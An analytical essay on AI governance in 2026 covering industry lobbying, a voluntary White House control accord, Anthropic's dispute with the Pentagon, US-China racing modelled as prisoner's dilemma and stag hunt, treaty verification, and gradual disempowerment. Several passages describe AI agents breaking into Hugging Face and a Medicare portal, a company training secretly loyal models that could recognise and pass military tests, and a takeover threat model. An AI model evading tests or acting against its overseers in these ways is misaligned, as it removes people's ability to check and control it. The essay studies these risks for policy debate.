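The AI industry is funding both sides of the political fight over AI regulation, though not equally. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million that favours light national rules over stricter ones set by US states. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

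The Democrats who won in November are preparing many AI bills, so the larger fund didn't get a Congress uninterested in AI rules, if that was its goal. The money may still have affected what those bills will contain.

Clearer evidence comes from New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. AI companies lobbied against the law but didn't stop it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

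### The White House accord

Companies also gain influence when a government lets them write the standards. On 29 September 2026 six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign.

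The document is one page long and describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

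None of this is legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so companies have a lot of freedom to decide who checks them and how. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

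A company that breaks a public commitment it signed might still face some consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat the broken promise as deception. But the president can now fire the commissioners, so a company he favors has less to worry about.

An outside auditor could have been useful at OpenAI before the July breach, when staff missed or failed to act on several warnings. The promise that models won't hack anyone is less useful, since OpenAI presumably never wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become the first draft of laws regulating their own companies.

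### Developers who ask for rules

Some signatories had publicly asked for more than the accord contains. OpenAI, for example, had endorsed compulsory outside reviews. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that developers let in outside evaluators, coordinate on how fast they advance and support cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to letting in evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The accord's four layers include outside evaluation, but none limits the pace of development.

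The companies would struggle to coordinate a slowdown by themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and each has reason to suspect the others of cheating. They would probably need the government to permit the agreement and check that everyone keeps to it. Trump prefers self-policing, so at the moment the federal government is not imposing rules for the companies to escape.

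Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, claims that AI executives have "engineered a slow-motion panic" and that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation in the trillions, while the leading AI companies were probably unprofitable and faced cheaper Chinese competitors. A company in that position might favor rules that its cheaper rivals can't afford to follow.

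The claim about an engineered panic is the weaker part of Stoller's argument. One of the warnings he discusses came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, so it is unlikely to have been meant to promote them. Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't work for either company, had been giving similar warnings for years. The intrusion at Hugging Face also happened, regardless of why people talked about it, and Stoller accepts that there have been dangerous events.

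Stoller's argument about who writes the rules is much stronger, and the accord is good evidence for it. But a rule can help a company and still be worth having. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put American tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, and its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because they expected advertising limits to protect the market leader. The law still gave the agency real power over cigarettes. Stoller's objection is a reason for legislators to get technical advice from people the developers don't pay, but it doesn't justify leaving developers alone, and he doesn't claim that it does.

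### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most detailed evidence on whether a company can become indispensable to the state comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

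That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

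On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He told its representatives that he had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

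Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies began blocking Claude that day. The military gave itself six months to stop using it, which suggests that it relied on Claude too much to stop immediately but could still manage without it.

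Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. The law before her concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but held that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider boycott.

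The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done so by training restrictions into Claude, whatever its motives. It also viewed the case as an ordinary contract dispute, whereas Lin had seen retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

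The case isn't over. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request in November. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

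*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, sides with the Pentagon. It argues that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military operations. The argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. However, Anthropic had little control to give up. Lin found that its usage policy for the military was purely contractual. Once a model was running on military systems, the company couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it.

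The dispute doesn't show that either side is generally stronger. The Pentagon could remove Claude because other companies sold similar models, but it never got the unrestricted Claude it had demanded. Anthropic could afford to refuse because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1% of its annualised revenue by the summer. The wider boycott was a far bigger threat, and a judge, who is also part of the state, protected the company from it.

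The government also remained interested in Anthropic's products. In April, according to news reports the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, the company's newest model at the time. If Anthropic had been the only company with such a model, Hegseth's remark about other vendors would have been a bluff.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government had more leverage in June, when it used export controls rather than its position as a customer. It banned foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the ban directly caused the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic disagreed publicly but obeyed. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's complaint that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

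Officials lifted the controls after 18 days, but according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its security commitments. Anthropic could therefore be penalized for breaking its promises to the department, whereas the accord sets no penalty for the six companies if they break theirs.

The state still relied on companies for expertise. Gold reports that the way around Fable's safeguards came from a "trusted partner" of the government, which CNN learned was Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Officials then spent over two weeks working with Anthropic to determine whether the model was safe to restore. They had the power to withdraw it, but they apparently needed Amazon to find the problem and Anthropic to fix it.

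### Could a company overpower a government?

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company could eventually become more powerful than its own government. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress. Her argument has roughly three premises:

1. Only AI can defend people against advanced AI, so police forces and armies will come to depend on it.
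2. AI will speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in capability.
3. One company will have such a lead when this happens, and nobody will close the gap in time.

If all three are true, the company could sell the government an AI system that was secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or it could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra doesn't claim this is inevitable. She says much depends on how quickly AI speeds up its own development.

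The formula for growth during a legislative delay also applies to a company's lead over its rivals, which depends on how fast capability grows. A three-month lead makes a company's AI about 1.7 times as capable as its rivals' if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every half month.

Cotra's own description of the present suggests that no company has a decisive lead. She writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. Stoller describes fierce competition between the companies, which would be unlikely if one of them were far ahead. But customers compare released models, and a company could be further ahead internally in ways that outsiders would have trouble detecting.

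There is modest evidence that research is accelerating. If the speedup that METR found at Anthropic halved the doubling time from four months to two, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 2.8, which is noticeable but far below 64. To reach 64, the acceleration would have to grow a great deal and continue despite a limited supply of chips for experiments.

The Pentagon dispute is evidence about how far the state depends on AI companies, since the military used one company's AI but could plan to replace it within six months. That plan worked only because there were alternatives, so the premise that the state depends on a company relies heavily on the premise that the company has a lead over its rivals. The company's inability to alter a deployed model does not fully address Cotra's worry that someone could train disloyalty into it before deployment. The military tests models before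 using them, but a disloyal model might pass if it recognises the test.

A company with even a large lead in software would still need to turn it into military power. If a rival is three months behind and follows the same path, the leader has about three months before the rival reaches its current level. In that time it would have to design weapons, get materials, and build and test the weapons, all without the government noticing. Officials would know where its data centres were and could cut their power. Cotra could reply that superhuman AI would shorten all these steps, and that officials can't respond to a lead they don't know about. That seems possible, but it is speculation, because nobody has built such AI.

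A commenter on the essay thinks a company takeover is less likely than the government partly or fully nationalising the companies. The events of 2026 fit nationalisation better, since Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's services and the Commerce Department took the company's best models off the market. Nationalisation isn't necessarily reassuring, because it would give the president the same concentrated power.

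Cotra suggests two remedies, both of which would need outside verification. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody could keep a secret advantage, and would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The sales rule conflicts with other safety measures, since it would have required Anthropic to sell Mythos to anyone, and Anthropic first limited the model to selected partners because it was so good at finding software weaknesses. Training models to obey the law is easier to support, though someone would have to decide what the law requires when courts disagree, as two did over similar laws in Anthropic's case.

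### The East India Company

A private company has overpowered governments before. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, won the right to collect taxes there in 1765, and had an army of about 200,000 by the early nineteenth century. It also had influence in Britain because many members of Parliament owned its shares.

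The East India Company never overpowered Britain. It held its trading monopoly by charter, which Parliament could change, and when it ran short of money in 1772 it had to ask the government for a rescue. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in 1773 passed a law that began government supervision of it. More laws followed, and the Crown took over the company's territory in 1858 after a major rebellion. Britain gained full control, but this took 85 years from the first law, and a famine under the company's rule had killed millions of people in Bengal before that law passed.

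The comparison with the East India Company supports Cotra's claim that a company can gradually gain a state's powers while its government mostly enjoys the profits. It doesn't suggest that a company could defeat its home government. The East India Company had soldiers and ruled land months away by ship, whereas American AI companies have no soldiers and keep much of their equipment within reach of American police. But Parliament had decades to correct its mistakes, and Cotra's scenario might allow only months.

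The comparison may be more useful for countries that buy their AI from American companies. Like Bengal, they would be dealing with a foreign company that their laws don't easily reach and whose home government has its own reasons to support it.

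## Rivalry between states and the limits of national control

The American government could order Anthropic's models off the market in June, but it couldn't have done that to a model in Beijing. China has similar power over its own developers, and since 2023 it has required security assessments for many public chatbots. Neither government wants to slow AI development alone, even if both fear what advanced AI may do and could apparently slow it together by restraining their own companies.

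The US and Chinese governments can each control what their own developers do, but neither controls how fast AI advances, because that depends on both countries. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the White House met the six companies in September's accord again on 3 December, and that they committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Even if all six keep their word, the standards won't bind any company in China.

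### Racing and restraint as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain their developers or to race. If both choose restraint, each gets 0. A state that races alone gains a lead worth *G*, and the state it leaves behind loses *L*. Each state that races also makes a disaster more likely, which adds *D* to the expected harm to each state. If both race, neither gains a lead and each faces an expected harm of 2*D*.

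With *G* = 2, *L* = 4 and *D* = 1, the payoffs are as follows (the American payoff comes first):

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **United States races** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets −2 by racing and −5 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, and so does China. Both therefore race and get −2 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had held back. This is known as a prisoner's dilemma.

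Now raise *D* to 3 and change nothing else:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **United States races** | −1, −7 | −6, −6 |

A state that races against a restrained rival now gets −1, so it would rather restrain too. But if the rival races, racing is slightly better than restraint (−6 against −7). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare. Whether the two states restrain or race depends on whether they trust each other. With these numbers, a state should restrain if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

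### Which beliefs change the game

If a state would lose more by falling behind (*L*) than it would gain by leading (*G*), the game depends on the size of *D*. It is a prisoner's dilemma if *D* is less than *G*, and a stag hunt if *D* is between *G* and *L*. If *D* is greater than *L*, a state should hold back even if its rival races. Someone who thinks *D* is zero sees no reason for restraint.

The same two states can therefore face different games depending on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 30. If they think each state's racing adds a 1 in 30 chance of disaster, *D* is 1 and they face a prisoner's dilemma. If they think it adds a 1 in 10 chance, *D* is 3 and they face a stag hunt.

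Whether racing makes sense depends on the kind of danger as well as its size. If the main worry is an AI system that nobody can control, winning the race gives the winner little protection and a lead isn't worth much, so *D* is large and *G* is small. If the main worry is what a rival would do with a better AI system, falling behind looks terrible and racing looks like self-defence. Two officials who agree that AI is extremely dangerous could still disagree about whether to slow down, if one mainly fears losing control of AI and the other mainly fears China.

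Restraint works only if both states believe in the danger. If the US government thinks *D* is 1, it will race whatever China does. A Chinese government that thinks *D* is 3 will then race too, even though it expects a result of −6 for everyone.

The model is crude. Governments can slow down a little instead of stopping, and competition between companies speeds up development whatever governments prefer. States also choose repeatedly, which should encourage restraint, since each can respond to the other's racing by racing itself. But that works only if each can see what the other is doing and a brief lead doesn't settle the contest permanently.

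### What Trump and Xi have agreed

On 24 September, the day of his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets this as continued opposition to guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Four days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in talks that left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The White House announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*,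 2026). But the Chinese government's nearly identical text still uses "AI", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both texts.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. More than seven weeks later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

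Trump and Xi were due to work out the details on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Daily Sabah reports that before their talks, Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", but also called for care with the technology's "bad elements". Xi repeated that AI must remain under human control and asked the two countries to coordinate against its safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not published one when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Neither government seems to have published rules for the channel since.

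Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, saying that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or how they would apply. A deal between two countries is compatible with opposing global regulation, so he wasn't necessarily contradicting what he had said the day before.

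Bessent also told CNBC the same day that both presidents wanted a human involved in every major military operation. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control in general but no limits on military systems. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

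None of this slows either country down. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This is prisoner's dilemma reasoning. Xi's statements sound more like a stag hunt, but speeches are weak evidence of what a government believes. China has less access to advanced chips, so it could call for limits on AI partly because they would hold back the United States.

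The channel could still be useful, because a country gives up little by warning a rival about an accident and doesn't have to stop racing. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the Chinese government might suspect an attack by the American state, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the American government can pass on only what it knows, and a developer may not notice an incident for weeks, as in the Medicare case. Bessent also hoped that the two countries would share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would help both countries find dangers and could bring their estimates of *D* closer together.

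### Why promises need checking

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to restrain changes none of the payoffs, so each state still does better by racing. A promise should help more in a stag hunt, where each state wants to restrain if the other will. But a state that secretly plans to race also benefits from its rival's restraint, since its payoff is −1 instead of −6, so it would make the same promise as an honest state. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

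Inspection can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose an inspector has a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to resume racing before it falls behind. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that cheats gets 1 if it isn't caught in time and −2 if it is. Its expected payoff is 1 − 3*q*, which is less than the 0 it would get from restraint if *q* is more than one third. A country that stood to lose 5 from a missed violation would probably want a much higher chance of detection than one third.

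Early detection is the harder requirement. If capability doubles every four months, a state that started cheating the day after an annual inspection could be eight times ahead by the next one. Inspectors would need something closer to continuous monitoring.

To enforce rules on AI training, governments would have to know where advanced chips are and what they are being used for. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers keep enough records to prove how they trained it. Inspectors would check the records against the snapshots, and governments would track chip sales to make sure nobody had built up a secret stock.

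This would cover large training runs fairly well but other kinds of progress badly. A better training method could produce a stronger model on the same number of chips, and inspectors couldn't detect that by counting chips. A state might also refuse inspections to keep a rival away from its most valuable secrets. A government can't make credible promises about companies whose work it can't inspect, so compulsory audits of American companies would help Washington reach an agreement with other states.

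The agreement on military AI has none of these mechanisms. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill on both sides, because the records look much the same whether an officer thinks about each of a machine's recommendations or approves every one within a second.

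### Two arms-control treaties

People who think the rivalry is exaggerated can reply that states with far worse relations have limited dangerous technologies before. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country inspected the other's bases and stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The United States left the treaty in 2019 because it believed Russia had built a banned missile, but by the American account Russia tested that missile after inspections had ended in 2001.

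The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The two governments had very different views of how much they could gain from biological weapons, and signing the convention didn't change those views.

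AI has something in common with both technologies. Inspectors can find a large data centre and count what is inside, much as they can with a missile plant, but a finished model is easy to copy, as a germ is. The precedents therefore give some hope for a limit on the largest training runs and much less for a ban on particular uses.

AI also differs from missiles in ways that make an agreement harder. A missile has one use and belongs to a government, while the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and they mostly belong to private companies. Neither side had to give up a profitable industry in 1987. The INF talks took about six years, including a long break, but missiles changed slowly enough for the treaty to remain relevant.

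The sceptics are probably right that some talk of a race is overdone. Bessent himself said that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If so, the United States could slow down briefly without losing its lead, so *L* is small for now. A lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in models, but it should make the choice less urgent than many American officials suggest.

### States without leading developers

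The payoff tables leave out most countries. These countries would share the harm from a disaster, but they have no developers to restrain, so they can't reduce *D* that way. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Shenzhen summit that the lack of global governance of AI poses an "enormous risk".

Control over access to their markets gives these countries some power, and smaller ones could get better terms by adopting the same requirements together. But this power applies only to companies that want to sell something. OpenAI's agent wasn't a product on the Australian market when it got into the Medicare portal, so Australia could have punished the company afterwards by closing its market, but the threat of that wouldn't have kept the agent out.

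Shared institutions can provide expertise that a small country couldn't afford alone. Several governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. These bodies can advise governments on risks, but they can't compel a developer to hand over a model. China is offering another form of cooperation through AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, which it formed at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). A country with few alternatives may find such a partnership attractive, though it could become dependent on Beijing instead of Washington.

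A government can also build its own computing capacity and run open-weights models on it. A foreign government can't then cut off its access the way Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. A country with data centres but no suitable open model would still have been cut off.

The chips are a bigger obstacle. A new American rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries, but it also gives Washington a say over how much computing power the five countries can build. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the five countries can't count on this exemption because Trump said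 the day after the meeting that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

A few states have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in principle ask for favorable terms in return for access to those machines. So far it has mostly restricted ASML's sales to China in line with American wishes.

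## What happens to democracy if rulers need fewer people

A government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to let AI do more of the work in its economy, its offices and its army. People do most of that work now, and the dependence argument warns that rulers may treat them worse once they no longer need them to do it. It has four premises:

1. Rulers have needed many people as workers and taxpayers, as officials, and as soldiers.
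2. That need has restrained them.
3. AI could replace people in each of these roles.
4. Elections, courts and other institutions wouldn't restrain rulers for long once the need had gone.

All four premises could be true even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The first is hard to dispute for modern states, but the other three are much less certain.

### Whether need restrains rulers

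Workers can strike, taxpayers can cheat or leave, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people's ability to withhold cooperation may do more than elections to keep states useful to their citizens. It draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for money and soldiers.

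South Korea came close to losing its democracy on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he didn't carry out the order. A machine that obeyed the president would have carried it out. The lawmakers who got into the building voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

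But rulers who need people don't always give them rights. The Black Death made workers scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. Serfdom faded in England over the next two centuries, while landowners further east tied their peasants more tightly to the land. The Soviet Union needed millions of workers and soldiers, and it ruled them by terror. Kulveit and colleagues give public education as an example of what rulers' dependence on people has produced, citing the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. Her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal rebellions, to teach children to obey.

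The second premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. Rulers' need for people protects those people if they can act together to withhold what the rulers need. On this reading, AI would remove one of democracy's supports but leave others in place, at least for a while.

### The slow version

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

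Each company or ministry that replaces people with AI gains an advantage over those that refuse, so AI can replace people widely without anyone planning it. This can start before AI is good enough to do the work. A student who expects AI to do accountancy in ten years has less reason to study accountancy now, which leaves fewer accountants and a stronger case for using AI.

The paper separates two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, with less crime and better public services, but their votes matter less because politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them.

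The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would protect households from the market but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays mostly about money. In their account, governments build schools and run fair courts partly because educated, secure people produce more and pay more tax. If AI produces nearly everything, this spending stops paying for itself. They concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, and that the Enlightenment mattered as well as material incentives, but they expect the incentives to outweigh both in the long run.

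The two works disagree about who would end up with power. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity as a whole could lose it, while Drago and Laine expect that a small number of people would hold it, at least for a time. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power but finds little argument that the heads of leading states and AI companies would too, unless their AI systems turned against them. That seems a fair criticism of the claim that humanity as a whole could lose power. But democracy would still end if a few dozen executives and officials ran the country.

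### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country's income is 1,000, of which 600 is wages, close to the American share for the past century. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then doubles the country's income but replaces many of its workers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits of a few AI firms | 40 | 1,400 |
| Other profits | 360 | 400 |
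| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax from AI firms | 8 | 280 |
| Tax from other profits | 72 | 80 |
| Total tax revenue | 260 | 420 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |
| Share of revenue from AI firms | 3% | 67% |

Wages have fallen by two thirds, but the government has 62% more money than before.

Now suppose the government can raise wages by 10% by spending 10 on schools. Before the change, wages rise by 60 and bring in another 18 in tax, so the treasury gains 8. Afterwards, wages rise by 20 and bring in another 6, so the treasury loses 4. A finance minister who cares only about revenue would now close the schools, even though they still raise wages by 10%.

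Strikes also lose force. Before the change, a month-long general strike that stopped the whole economy would cost the government a twelfth of its yearly revenue, or about 8%. Afterwards, the AI firms would keep running, and the same strike would cost about 3% at most. If one AI firm that paid half of the sector's tax moved abroad, the government would lose a third of its revenue, so ministers would probably listen to that firm.

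The example leaves out votes. Most adults would still rely on wages or public money, and a government that closed their schools could lose the next election. The table shows that keeping the schools open would go against the government's financial interest, which isn't true today. The fourth premise concerns how long voters could make the government keep them open anyway.

It also assumes that the AI firms make huge profits and pay tax in the country. If several firms sell much the same thing, competition should push down their prices, and customers would get most of the benefit. If the firms are foreign, as they would be for most countries, the country loses wage tax and gains little in return. Those governments would be poorer but would still need whatever tax their people could pay, so this part of the argument applies mainly to the United States, China and perhaps a few others.

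Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The share of revenue from such sources is a useful measure of a government's exposure, but Norway's example suggests it doesn't determine what the government will do.

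### What oil states show

Governments funded mainly by oil already have some of the independence from taxpayers that AI might bring. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely more on rents (income from owning something scarce) than on taxing their people's work.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) makes the best-known statistical case that oil harms democracy. In data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low and spending high, so people have less reason to demand a say. It also pays for security forces. Finally, oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that often make them harder to rule.

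Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in far more than oil, and a country may have been authoritarian long before it produced oil. The causation can also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources because few other industries survive.

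Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to address these problems in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of traits of a country that don't change. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (the same Ross) replied that looking at the long history as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the money from developing countries' oil. Andersen and Ross argue that oil started to hinder transitions to democracy only after governments took control of that money.

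If they are right, it matters a lot who collects the profits from AI. If a company keeps its profits or books them in a tax haven, the government still depends on its other taxpayers. The curse would be more likely in a country that taxed its AI firms heavily or owned them, but heavy taxation is also the obvious way to share the gains.

Norway found its oil after decades as a stable democracy with an honest civil service. It now has a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. According to Drago and Laine, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This suggests that an established democracy can withstand oil wealth, but that building one after the discovery is harder.

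Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that such differences arise because fear of revolt leads some autocrats to spend money on their people. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect on a ruler whose machines could spot one early.

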